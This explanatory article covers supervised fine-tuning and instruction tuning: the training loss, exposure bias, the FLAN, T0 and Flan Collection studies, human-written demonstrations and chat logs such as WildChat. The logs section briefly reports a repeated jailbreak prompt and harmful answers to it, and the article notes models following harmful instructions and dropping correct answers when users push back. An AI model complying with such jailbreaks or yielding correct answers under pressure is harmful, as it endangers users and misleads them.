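# Supervised fine-tuning and instruction tuning of language models

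## What supervised fine-tuning does to a language model

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) further trains a language model on requests paired with good responses. Developers use it to turn a model that continues text into one that answers questions and carries out instructions. It is usually an early step in training a chat assistant.

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To generate text, a program picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. During pretraining, developers feed the model a large amount of text, mostly from the web, and adjust its parameters to raise the probability it assigns to the token that actually came next. A model that has been pretrained but not trained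 as an assistant is called a base model.

Nothing in pretraining marks text as a request that needs a reply. A prompt is the text a model receives, and a response is the text it generates next. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on training after pretraining, shows the consequence with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a base model from Meta, continued with George W. Bush's name, then with the governor of Florida, a deadline under a gambling law, the rights of plant breeders and facts about the year 2009. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant that the Allen Institute for AI built on Llama 3.1, wrote that Bush was president in 2006, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

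Both models produced the right name but differed in what came after it. Tülu 3 had also gone through other kinds of training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of SFT. An exercise in Lambert's book comes closer by applying SFT alone to OLMo 2 1B, a base model with about a billion parameters. The training data is No Robots, a set of roughly 10,000 examples written by people. At first the model rambles, repeats the prompt and garbles the markers that separate speakers. After a few hundred training steps, it gives concise answers to the same prompts and ends them cleanly.

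### The training objective

A demonstration is a prompt paired with a response that the model should learn to reproduce. SFT adjusts the model's parameters, written θ, to raise the probability of the responses in a collection of demonstrations. For a prompt x and a response with tokens y₁ to yₙ, the loss (the quantity that training reduces) is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

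Each term in the training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to one response token, given the prompt and the earlier response tokens.

A base model might well follow the prompt "What is the capital of France?" with the same question about Germany and Italy. The response in the demonstration is "Paris.", which is three tokens: the name, the full stop and a special token that ends the response. The following calculation uses invented probabilities.

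| Response token | Probability under the model | Negative natural logarithm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Paris | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| full stop | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| end of response | 0.8 | 0.22 |

The total loss is 2.30, and the mean per token is 0.77. The three probabilities multiply to 0.1, whose negative logarithm is 2.30, so the total loss measures how improbable the whole response is under the model.

The full stop contributes more than half of the total loss, and training pushes hardest on it, although the first token contains the response's only fact. The loss has no term that distinguishes facts from punctuation or good responses from bad ones, so only the choice of demonstrations steers the model toward good responses. A different correct answer, such as "It is Paris", gets no credit. It may even become less likely as "Paris." becomes more likely, because the probabilities of all possible responses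 sum to one.

Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss formula as pretraining. It differs mainly in its data and in a loss mask that normally leaves the prompt's tokens out of the sum. *Towards Alignment-Centric Paradigm* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2025) divides the total loss over a dataset by the number of response tokens rather than the number of examples, to avoid a bias from response length.

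### Neighbouring methods

Continued pretraining applies the same loss to every token of additional documents, such as legal or medical text. This improves the model's predictions of that kind of text, but the training data does not consist of requests and replies.

Prompting with examples, or in-context learning, does not change the model's parameters. The user puts a few worked examples before the request, and their effect ends with that context. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, compared prompting with training at the same model size. Human graders preferred InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 in 85% of cases, and to GPT-3 with examples in its prompt in 71%. Examples in the prompt therefore closed some of the gap, though InstructGPT's training included more than SFT.

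Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, where a judge has preferred one response to the other. It shifts the model towards the preferred response and away from the other. Each pair therefore includes an example of what to avoid, which a demonstration lacks. Some methods, such as direct preference optimization (DPO), update the model on the pairs directly, while others first train a reward model that predicts the judge's choice.

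In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates its own responses, and training updates it according to the reward they receive. The reward may come from a reward model or from a program that checks the answer, as in mathematics. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the SFT and RL updates. Both change the log-probability of a response, but SFT takes the response from a dataset, while RL takes it from the model and weights the change by the reward.

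On-policy data are responses sampled from the model being trained, while off-policy data come from people, other models or earlier versions of the same model. Demonstrations are usually off-policy. Researchers use these terms loosely, however, and Lambert notes that work on preference training often counts responses from a slightly earlier checkpoint as on-policy.

Many demonstrations now come from distillation, which trains one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). The simplest form is SFT on responses the teacher generated. Another form trains the student on the teacher's probabilities for the entire vocabulary at every position, so the training signal includes other likely tokens as well as the one the teacher chose. In on-policy distillation, the student generates the response, and the teacher's probabilities provide the training signal for each token.

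To measure how far a student is from its teacher, or how far a tuned model has moved from its starting point, researchers use the KL divergence. For two distributions P and Q over the same outcomes,

$$D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The KL divergence between two distributions P and Q is zero when they agree, and its value depends on their order. Suppose a demonstrator uses two phrasings equally often and the model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence is 0.51 with the demonstrator as P and 0.37 with the model as P. As Lambert explains, minimizing the SFT loss against a fixed demonstrator amounts to minimizing the divergence with the demonstrator as P, which averages over what the demonstrator writes. On-policy distillation typically minimizes the divergence with the student as P, which averages over what the student writes. RL recipes often subtract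 a KL penalty from the reward to keep the model near its starting point.

### How errors can accumulate

During SFT, the model predicts each token from the demonstrator's earlier tokens, even where it would have written something different. In use, it continues from its own earlier tokens. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. Suppose a demonstration works through a calculation that includes 7 × 8 = 56. If the tuned model writes 54 at that point, it continues from a context unlike those in the demonstrations, which makes a second mistake more likely.

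The worry that mistakes compound is older than chat assistants. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) studied programs that learn by copying an expert, for instance to steer a car in a racing game. Training on a fixed record of the expert's actions is called behaviour cloning, and SFT is a case of it. If the trained program errs with probability ε per step in the situations the expert visits, it can make as many as T²ε mistakes on average over T steps. This is because the first mistake can happen at any of the T steps, with probability ε each time, and can spoil up to T steps. If ε is 0.001 and T is 100, the program would average 0.1 mistakes if they never compounded, but the bound allows an average of up to 10.

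In DAgger, a remedy for compounding mistakes, the learner acts, the expert gives the right action for the situations the learner reached, and the learner is retrained with those answers added to the data. Mistakes then grow in proportion to T, the number of steps, as long as the expert could recover quickly from a wrong step.

Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, looked for exposure bias in a 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2. They had the model continue 20,000 openings of 50 tokens to a length of up to 512 tokens, and scored the results against a GPT-2 fine-tuned on the same source of text, which stood in for a perfect writer. Accumulated error grew almost with the square of the length. The method of picking tokens made a large difference. Always taking the most probable token produced 61% more error than a model without accumulation would make, and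 sampling produced 39% more, so the training objective cannot be the only cause. The study is weak evidence about current assistants because it tested a small model on continuing text and the reference model was imperfect.

Theory has since weakened the case further. Lambert treats the quadratic bound as an analogy for language models, because it counts steps on which learner and expert choose different actions, whereas SFT fits probabilities over the whole vocabulary. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024), by Foster and colleagues, analysed copying with the logarithmic loss that SFT uses. *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?* (2026), by Zhang, Gai and colleagues, summarizes the result that if the student can represent the expert's behaviour exactly, methods like DAgger need no fewer examples in the worst case than plain copying.

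Zhang and colleagues then tested that condition on arithmetic puzzles and mathematics problems, with models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. They trained a model with RL to create an expert, then ran SFT on the expert's responses, starting from the model as it was before RL. Since expert and student shared an architecture and a starting point, the student could certainly represent the expert. SFT matched the expert's accuracy, and on-policy distillation from the same expert was neither more accurate nor faster to train. When the demonstrations came from a different source, the student trained with SFT was much less accurate than that source. For grade-school mathematics problems, the source was DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a far stronger model that solves over 95% of them.

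The proposed explanation does not depend on a long chain of errors and applies even to a single decision. A strong expert may rarely write the kind of solution that a small student could learn, so a fixed set of its responses contains few usable examples. However, an expert made from the student by RL also writes much as the student already does, so similarity of style could account for some of the experiment's success. On either reading, the fit between demonstrator and student matters, and length alone does not make SFT fail. The fit is poorer in ordinary practice, where people or much larger models write the demonstrations.

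### Where SFT sits in a training pipeline

InstructGPT set the early pattern in 2022 of starting with SFT and ending with RL. Human graders preferred the responses of its 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Lambert describes that recipe and two later ones, across which the SFT stage grew larger and then became several stages.

| Model | Training after pretraining, in order | Demonstrations |
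| --- | --- | --- |
| InstructGPT (2022) | SFT, reward model, RL | about 10,000 |
| Tülu 3 (2024) | SFT, preference training, RL on checkable answers | about 1 million |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | SFT, RL, SFT, RL | over 100,000, then about 800,000 |

A developer might return to SFT after RL to teach a model the solutions RL found along with the other skills an assistant needs. For DeepSeek-R1's second SFT stage, the developers sampled responses from the RL-trained model, kept the good ones and mixed them with general material, using about three reasoning examples for every general one.

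Recipes from 2026 vary more. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), a report on a model for on-device agents, describes SFT followed by on-policy distillation and then RL. SFT teaches the model task formatting, instruction following and reasoning style from human-written and synthetic demonstrations of mathematics, coding, tool use and general requests. The developers went through each dataset only about once to keep some variety in the model's responses for the later stages. According to Lambert, other laboratories begin with general SFT, train separate specialist models with more SFT and RL, and then distil them into one model. Kimi K3 was distilled from nine specialist models.

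SFT comes later in the pipeline for a much smaller model, described in *Limite 1B* (2026). Training starts with a long distillation stage and a short round of preference training, followed by two RL runs and then a brief SFT stage on reasoning traces (written intermediate steps) of up to 131,000 tokens. The developers averaged the resulting parameters with those from the second RL run and put the average through another short SFT stage. *Limite 1B* describes SFT as introducing targeted capabilities and RL as sharpening them. This gives SFT a larger role than Lambert's description of it as teaching format and the basis of instruction following.

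## Instruction tuning on many tasks

Fine-tuning on a single task, such as sorting film reviews into positive and negative, produces a model specialized for that task. The task is the same in every example, so the model can lower its loss without using the instruction, and developers often leave it out. Multitask instruction tuning mixes demonstrations of many tasks and describes the task in each prompt. The same article may appear once with a request for a summary and once with a request for a translation, so the model predicts the response better if it uses the request. Developers hope the model will then carry out instructions for tasks it has not seen. They test this on held-out tasks, which are kinds of task they kept out of training.

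The first large collections reused labelled datasets that researchers had built to test language software. A template, which is a piece of text with gaps for the data, turns each labelled example into a prompt and a response. In natural language inference, for instance, an example consists of a premise, a hypothesis and a label, which records whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. Suppose the premise is "Snow closed the mountain road on Monday", the hypothesis is "Cars used the mountain road on Monday" and the label is contradiction. Three templates could produce these demonstrations:

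| Prompt | Response |
| --- | --- |
| If "Snow closed the mountain road on Monday" is true, is it also true that "Cars used the mountain road on Monday"? | no |
| Snow closed the mountain road on Monday. Does this imply, contradict or leave open the claim that cars used the road on Monday? Options: implies, contradicts, leaves open. | contradicts |
| Write a sentence that contradicts this one: Snow closed the mountain road on Monday. | Cars used the mountain road on Monday. |

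The first prompt's wording follows a template from *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (Webson, Raffel and colleagues, 2021). With the last prompt, the model writes the hypothesis instead of judging it.

### FLAN and the held-out cluster test

Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, converted 62 public datasets in this way and tuned LaMDA-PT, a base model with 137 billion parameters, on them. They called the tuned model FLAN. They wrote ten templates for each dataset, up to three of which reversed the task, and used at most 30,000 examples per dataset. For classification tasks, the prompt ended with a list of the permitted answers.

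The researchers sorted the datasets into twelve clusters by type, such as translation, sentiment analysis and inference, to decide what counted as a new task. They tuned a separate model for each cluster they tested, leaving out all of that cluster's datasets, so FLAN's published scores come from several models. Leaving out a whole cluster is a stricter test than leaving out a single dataset, because a model tuned on one inference dataset has already been trained on the task in the others. When they tested inference, the researchers also left out paraphrase detection because the two tasks are so similar. They could only leave tasks out of the tuning data, so the pretraining text may have contained similar tasks or even test examples. A search for overlapping text gave no sign that this had substantially raised the scores.

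FLAN beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither had worked examples in the prompt (the zero-shot setting). It also beat GPT-3 with worked examples (the few-shot setting) on 10 datasets. These counts use the template that did best on a separate development set for each dataset, which slightly inflates FLAN's results. GPT-3 was also pretrained differently, so LaMDA-PT is the better comparison. On the hardest part of ANLI, an inference dataset where guessing scores 33%, LaMDA-PT scored 39% and FLAN averaged a clearly better but still low 47% across its templates.

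Instruction tuning helped less on tasks that already resembled ordinary text continuation. FLAN beat LaMDA-PT on only three of seven datasets that tested common sense or pronoun reference, most of which required completing a sentence or passage. Wei and colleagues also tuned models of five sizes and found large gains on held-out tasks at 68 and 137 billion parameters, but losses at 8 billion and below. They suggested that learning about 40 training tasks might use up a small model's capacity and leave it worse at other tasks.

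### What improved performance on new tasks

Results from other models soon complicated that explanation. Webson and colleagues built T0 by tuning an 11-billion-parameter version of T5, a model that reads the whole input before it generates any output. They trained T0 on 39 datasets and held out four types of task at once. T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 held-out datasets with about a sixteenth of the parameters, and a 3-billion-parameter version also improved with tuning. One of the two datasets where T0 fell short was HellaSwag, which asks for the end of a passage. This is consistent with FLAN's trouble with text continuation. Removing the instruction from the prompt raised T0's median accuracy on HellaSwag from 34% to 58%.

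T0 mainly added evidence that varied prompt wording helps. When the researchers increased the number of prompts per dataset from one to an average of 5.7, median accuracy rose on 8 of the 11 held-out datasets, and the gap between good and bad wordings narrowed on 7. Wei and colleagues had seen almost no benefit from additional templates. The templates may explain the difference, since 36 contributors wrote T0's and the organizers encouraged them to be creative. For example, one prompt for paraphrase detection describes a website administrator who wants to know whether two questions can be merged.

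In *Super-NaturalInstructions*, Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022) assembled a much larger collection of 1,616 tasks of 76 types from 88 contributors. The task definitions average 57 words, compared with 8 in FLAN. They trained Tk-Instruct, another 11-billion-parameter model based on T5, on 757 tasks and tested it on 119 others in English. It scored 62.0 on ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with a reference answer, while InstructGPT scored 52.1. This comparison favours Tk-Instruct because its training and test prompts shared a format that InstructGPT may never have seen. A model trained directly on the test tasks scored 74.3.

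Each doubling of the number of training tasks raised the held-out score by about the same amount, but adding examples stopped helping at around 64 per task. A 770-million-parameter model trained on 757 tasks scored 48.0, about the same as a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 128 tasks (48.4). With a fixed budget, it is therefore better to collect more kinds of task than more examples of each.

*The Flan Collection* (Longpre, Hou et al., 2023) combined the earlier collections with additional reasoning, dialogue and programming data, for 1,836 tasks in total. Its main test model, a 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5, scored higher on a standard set of multiple-choice questions than OPT-IML-Max, a model 58 times as large that other researchers had tuned on a rival collection.

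The new result was that mixing prompt formats helps. Earlier collections mostly trained models for prompts with worked examples (few-shot) or for prompts without them (zero-shot). Longpre and colleagues found that making just 5% of the training prompts few-shot improved zero-shot performance, although they had expected a trade-off between the two. They also removed one ingredient at a time and retrained the model. The table gives scores on MMLU (multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects) and on BIG-Bench Hard (23 difficult tasks), where the model wrote out its reasoning before answering.

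| Left out of training | MMLU, zero-shot | MMLU, few-shot | BIG-Bench Hard with reasoning, zero-shot | BIG-Bench Hard with reasoning, few-shot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 50.3 | 52.4 | 33.9 | 35.2 |
| Reasoning examples | 47.5 | 46.9 | 18.2 | 12.0 |
| Few-shot prompts | 47.3 | 38.7 | 18.6 | 23.3 |
| Turned-around tasks | 41.7 | 41.2 | 15.7 | 13.0 |
| Balance between data sources | 45.4 | 45.8 | 13.8 | 15.4 |

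Reasoning examples mattered most on tests that called for reasoning, and few-shot prompts mattered most on few-shot MMLU. Turned-around tasks made the largest difference to zero-shot MMLU, although they require no new data. Mixing formats slightly lowered some other scores. For example, the model trained without few-shot prompts scored higher on BIG-Bench Hard when it answered zero-shot without reasoning (27.6 against 26.2).

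Larger models did better in all of these studies, but instruction tuning seems to have hurt small models only in FLAN. Longpre and colleagues tuned five sizes of T5 on growing sets of tasks, and only the smallest reached its best held-out score before the full set of 1,836 tasks. If 40 tasks could use up the capacity of an 8-billion-parameter model, far smaller models should have started doing worse on held-out tasks long before that. Webson and colleagues suggest instead that the difference comes from T5's architecture and pretraining, in which the model fills gaps in text, and from their own more varied prompts. Neither team ran an experiment that separates these causes.

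### Whether the models follow the instructions

A model may score higher on a held-out task only because it has learned what an answer should look like, without using the instruction. Kung and Peng (2023) tested this possibility in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?* with the 770-million-parameter T5 and the Super-NaturalInstructions tasks.

Their first experiment removed the meaning from the task definitions. For classification tasks they kept only the list of labels, and for most other tasks they deleted the definition. In one task, the model must choose which of two sentences makes a story incoherent, and the stripped definition is only "Label: 1. Label: 2." Models trained and tested with stripped definitions scored almost as well as models given the originals. In a second experiment, the worked example in each training prompt had a wrong answer in the right format. With up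 to 50 training examples per task, this made almost no difference. At 200, models trained on correct worked examples scored slightly higher.

Kung and Peng found that before tuning, only 27% of T5's answers to the classification tasks were valid labels, and 13% were correct. After training on one example per task, 97% were valid and 43% were correct. Picking a valid label at random gives 42.6% accuracy, so nearly all of this early gain could come from learning to answer with a valid label. With 200 examples per task, accuracy rose to 52%.

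The same problem can make a capable model look weak. When Kung and Peng tested T0 on these tasks, it scored 34% on classification, worse than guessing, because about a third of its answers were not valid labels. Restricting its output to valid labels raised the score to 51%, higher than Tk-Instruct's.

These experiments are good evidence that format explains much of the gain on classification tasks, but they do not show that the models ignored instructions. The prompts with stripped definitions still had two worked examples from which a model could infer the task, and the prompts with a wrong example still had a definition. In an earlier test by Wang and colleagues that gave models only definitions, a 3-billion-parameter model trained on definitions scored 45.0, while one trained only on worked examples scored 22.4. Training on definitions evidently taught the model to use information in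 them, although part of that information may have been the list of labels.

Wei and colleagues retrained FLAN with the instructions removed, and its average score without worked examples fell from 55.2 to 37.3 over four held-out task clusters. When they replaced the instructions with the name of the task and dataset in both training and testing, the average was 47.0. They also froze FLAN and LaMDA-PT and trained only a short sequence of numerical inputs placed before each prompt. With the full training set of RTE, an inference dataset, FLAN reached 91.7% and LaMDA-PT 82.0%. Both had plenty of labelled examples to learn the answer format from, so format probably does not fully explain FLAN's lead.

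Other evidence also suggests that the training data matter. After submitting their paper, Kung and Peng tested Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model tuned on 52,000 varied instructions with responses from an OpenAI model. When they stripped the definitions at test time, Alpaca scored 9.6 points lower on tasks that require free text and 3.4 points lower on classification. Alpaca was therefore using the definitions, at least for free text. Unlike the models in the original test, however, it had never trained on stripped definitions. Kung and Peng also cite a concurrent study by Yin and colleagues (2023), who cut definitions down to the statement of what the user wants and found equal or better performance. A model therefore does not need much of what a long definition contains, but it may still need the request itself. Wu and colleagues (2023), whose work Han and colleagues summarize in their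 survey, examined the internal workings of tuned models and reported better recognition of instructions.

None of this settles how much of the skill comes from tuning. Kung and Peng acknowledge that base models may already understand instructions to some degree, and they did not test models with more than 7 billion parameters.

### From benchmark tasks to open-ended requests

People ask assistants for advice, drafts and explanations, while benchmark datasets mostly require answers that a program can score. Wang and colleagues list the skew towards short responses among the limitations of their collection. Because of the training loss, a model trained on a demonstration whose response is "no" learns only about one word and when to stop. It gets no practice in organizing an explanation or choosing how much detail to give, and adding more tasks of the same kind would not fix this.

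The ranking of models therefore depends on the test. Tk-Instruct beat InstructGPT on benchmark tasks, but OpenAI's graders, who judged responses to requests from its customers, preferred InstructGPT to versions of GPT-3 tuned on the FLAN and T0 data. Longpre and colleagues similarly report that models tuned with human feedback do well on open-ended tasks but worse on traditional ones. They expected human feedback and synthetic dialogue to add to benchmark data rather than replace it. They also found that tuning on benchmark data prepares a model for later training on a single task, since Flan-T5 learned single tasks faster and better than plain T5. In training mixtures from 2025 and 2026, benchmark tasks appear, if at all, alongside conversation, mathematics, code and tool use.

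## Demonstrations from people: written answers and conversation logs

People supply demonstrations either by writing answers for a developer that show how an assistant should respond, or by using a chatbot whose operator records the conversations. Real users write the requests in these logs, but a model writes the answers, so SFT on them is also a form of distillation. Both sources cover the open-ended requests that benchmark datasets mostly lack.

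### Answers written for training

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI to write the demonstrations for InstructGPT. The SFT stage used 12,725 training prompts, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. The contractors wrote 11,295 of them, because GPT-3's users rarely submitted instructions that OpenAI could use to train the first InstructGPT models. The other 1,430 came from customers who tried early InstructGPT models in OpenAI's web interface, where OpenAI repeatedly notified them that it could train on their inputs.

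The total overstates the variety of the data. For some tasks, a contractor wrote one instruction with several worked examples, and the researchers made several training prompts by pairing the instruction with different sets of those examples. The answers were also short, with a median length of 18 tokens for contractors' prompts and 39 for customers' prompts.

Even so, graders preferred the SFT model to GPT-3 on customers' requests, even when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. The researchers also tuned GPT-3 on the FLAN and T0 collections, using about 70 times as many examples as for the SFT model. Graders preferred the FLAN version to the SFT model in 29.8% of comparisons and the T0 version in 26.8%. The mix of tasks probably explains this result. Generation and brainstorming made up about 57% of customers' requests, while classification and question answering made up about 18%. The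 test gave the SFT model an advantage, since its training data included prompts from the same service and some graders had written its demonstrations. But a second group of contractors, who had written none of the training data, ranked the models similarly.

OpenAI kept these demonstrations private, but two public collections, Dolly and OpenAssistant, followed in 2023. Employees of the software company Databricks wrote Dolly, which has 15,011 requests with one answer each. Its answers average 91 tokens, compared with 212 for OpenAssistant (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024, *WildChat*). Dolly is entirely in English. It has no follow-up messages, so a model tuned on it alone gets no practice at continuing a conversation. It also contains almost no toxic requests, so the model has little chance to learn how to refuse them.

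*OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes how more than 13,500 volunteers, working in many languages, built the OpenAssistant dataset as conversation trees, one message at a time. A volunteer could write an opening request, answer as the assistant, reply as the user, or rate and rank others' messages. Each message could have several alternative replies, and every path down the tree is a valid conversation, so a request with three answers and two follow-ups to each answer yields six conversations of three messages. Developers can use the rankings to choose the path with the best answers.

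The collection holds 161,443 messages, but 52,159 of its 66,497 conversation trees consist of a single opening request, and only 10,968 trees are complete. A few very active volunteers wrote a large share of the messages. Kilcher and colleagues also warn that some people may have used automated tools to enter text, despite efforts to stop them, so some of the messages may not have been written by people.

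### Whose judgement the answers carry

People who write demonstrations decide what a good answer is, but they follow rules set by someone else. OpenAI told its contractors to prioritize helpfulness to the user over truthfulness and harmlessness when producing training data, but to do the reverse in the final evaluation. The researchers later wrote that perhaps the models' greatest limitation was that they usually follow an instruction even when doing so could cause harm, which is consistent with the priority on helpfulness in the training guidelines.

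OpenAI also screened its contractors with a test in which candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked model outputs and wrote answers to sensitive requests. It selected them partly by how closely their flags and rankings matched those of its own researchers, who also graded the written answers. Of the 19 contractors who answered a survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and about three quarters were under 35. Even after the screening, two contractors agreed on which output was better only about 73% of the time.

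Customers influenced InstructGPT through the requests they sent. OpenAI had first admitted them from a waiting list that began with its own employees, so the early users were skewed towards its own networks. Gaps in these requests also affected the model's answers. When a user asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT offered several theories, as if the premise were true. The researchers suspected that too few training prompts contained a false premise.

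Volunteers wrote the OpenAssistant data under guidelines that called for polite, concise and friendly answers, and for warnings about dangerous activities rather than refusals of whole categories of request. Kilcher and colleagues report that models trained on the data followed these guidelines closely. Most of the 270 volunteers who answered their survey were men.

Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) write in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* that annotators' judgements enter the data, while project managers and clients often choose which values take priority. This fits the InstructGPT case well. The contractors' own views probably mattered most where the instructions gave no guidance.

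### Logs of real conversations

ShareGPT is a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users posted on a website of the same name. It is best known for its use in training the Vicuna chatbot (*Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, 2026). Researchers later gathered larger logs by offering free chatbots. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) released *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, a set of conversations from a site where people could talk to one of 25 models or compare two side by side. Zhao and colleagues paid for public access to ChatGPT models and published the conversations as WildChat. Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) used public links to assemble *ShareChat*, which covers ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude.

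| Log | Conversations | How users agreed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ShareGPT | 94,145 | posted the conversation themselves |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 1,000,000 | accepted the site's terms of use |
| WildChat | 1,039,785 | accepted an agreement, then confirmed publication separately |
| ShareChat | 142,808 | created a public link |

WildChat's users gave the most explicit consent of these four groups, because a second window asked them specifically about publication. A person who creates a public link has agreed that others may read the conversation, which is not the same as agreeing to its use in research or training. Yan and colleagues see an advantage in such links, since people may behave differently when they know that researchers are watching. But people probably share their more interesting or successful conversations, so shared conversations are unlikely to be typical either.

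Careful consent is possible on a smaller scale. *EduWild* (2026) is a log of conversations with chatbots built by teachers, and both the teachers and the people who used the chatbots gave informed consent. However, 741 of its 1,726 usable conversations came from teachers trying out their own chatbots.

Conversations shared with a user's consent can still contain personal details, including details about other people, whom that consent does not cover. Zhao and colleagues used software to delete names, telephone numbers and similar items, and replaced internet addresses with codes. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026) warns that WildChat conversations still often contain private or identifiable information. Its researchers also linked conversations that they suspected came from one person using several addresses, although they did not try to identify anyone.

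People's requests vary heavily by site. In a sample of WildChat's English conversations, 61.9% of opening requests sought help with writing and 6.7% concerned code. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, Zheng and colleagues found that coding and software dominated. The two teams sorted requests by different methods, so the comparison is rough. Some topics are specific to one log. For instance, *WildVis* (2024) identifies a cluster of WildChat requests for prompts for the image generator Midjourney. Many visitors to the LMSYS site came to test models, and *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes the LMSYS conversations as evaluation sessions in which adversarial and explicit prompts tend to come early.

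Conversation logs contain enough toxic content to matter for training. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged at least one message in 5% of LMSYS-Chat-1M conversations. In WildChat, at least one of two detectors flagged 10.5% of user messages, though both flagged only 3.7%. Most of the flagged material was sexual. One prompt designed to make the chatbot drop its restrictions appears 3,903 times, from only 211 users, and 62% of the answers to it were flagged. Training on those conversations unfiltered would teach the model to comply with such prompts.

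Repetition was a larger problem in the later release, WildChat-4.8M, which runs to July 2025. Its makers removed 1.54 million toxic conversations, leaving about 3.2 million. For *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), researchers also removed duplicates, conversations already in the first WildChat, and those not in English, which left 1,016,665. A filter for frequently repeated seven-word phrases then cut that number to 247,830.

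Much of the repeated traffic may not be conversation. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) reports huge spikes in daily use late in the period and discards everything from September 2024 onwards. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) describes users pasting whole chat histories into their first message. Its researchers also filtered out every conversation that mentioned any of four characters from one video game, because a single user had generated so many of them. A log of millions of conversations can therefore hold far fewer useful requests than its size suggests.

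### What training on the logs gained

The early experiments used 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and scored them on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions whose answers GPT-4 grades out of ten. Zheng and colleagues measured 3.95 for the base model and 6.17 for Vicuna, which was trained on ShareGPT. They then trained a model on 45,000 LMSYS conversations with answers from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. It scored 6.03 with less than a tenth of Vicuna's training tokens.

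A third model, trained on 39,000 conversations chosen by users' votes from chats with open models, scored 5.86. Zheng and colleagues attribute the lower score to the open models' weaker answers. That is plausible, although this model also trained on only a little over half as many tokens as the second. They add that the LMSYS log may contain some of the test questions.

Zhao and colleagues trained WildLlama on part of WildChat with Vicuna's settings. In their test, it scored 6.35, against 6.13 for Vicuna. In direct comparisons, it beat Vicuna 31% of the time and lost 20% of the time. Raw logs were thus good enough to turn a 2023 base model into a usable assistant. The gain came largely from imitating stronger chatbots, so the result is weak evidence of how useful such old answers would be to a developer today.

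### When the user corrects the assistant

Suppose a user asks for a note that moves a meeting to Tuesday, and the chatbot writes "Thursday". The user replies, "No, I said Tuesday, not Thursday." The chatbot apologizes and writes a correct note, and the user leaves without replying.

If every answer in the log counts towards the loss, training makes the wrong note more likely. A developer can instead keep the wrong note as context but mask it, so that only the corrected note counts. This trains the model to recover from a mistake. The developer can also delete the middle of the conversation and pair the original request with the corrected note, without the apology. This works here because the request already contained the right day.

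It works less well when the user's second message adds something new. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) gives the example of a user who receives a plot and then asks for a label on the y-axis. A model trained to include the label in its first response learns to guess what the user wants before being asked. This is a good guess for axis labels, because most people want them, but it would be a bad guess if the second message had asked for red bars.

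The user's reaction is also evidence about the first answer, but its quality varies. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), the source of the Tuesday reply, separates corrections that supply the right information from bare complaints such as "You are wrong". It puts questions such as "Are you sure?" in a separate category, since a user may ask this even when the answer was right. If the chatbot then abandons a correct answer, the earlier answer is the better one to imitate.

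*Learning through Discernment* (2026) uses a stricter test, which starts by checking whether the user's reaction is a clear verdict on the result. Sarcasm, silence and thanks for the effort do not count. By that standard, a developer cannot judge the second note from the user's silent departure, but can still check it against the request.

Praise can also be misleading. Liu and colleagues found that, in the LMSYS log, requests whose answers users praised were of lower quality than randomly chosen ones. Many came from users encouraging the chatbot to produce harmful content. Feedback is also hard to detect automatically. When asked to label each user message as positive feedback, negative feedback or neither, GPT-4o-mini was right 55% of the time on fully annotated conversations.

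Liu and colleagues then tested whether complaints improve training data. They had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to users' requests, sometimes showing it the user's complaint, and ran SFT on 20,000 conversations for each variant. The table shows their results with WildChat data. WildBench has longer and harder requests than MT-Bench does, and higher scores are better on both.

| Training data | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Mistral, WildBench |
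| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 | 3.09 | −19.0 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 28.7 | 5.96 | 56.2 |
| New answers to requests that led to complaints | 6.38 | 28.0 | 5.77 | 51.7 |
| The same, written with the complaint in view | 6.86 | 23.4 | 6.32 | 31.8 |

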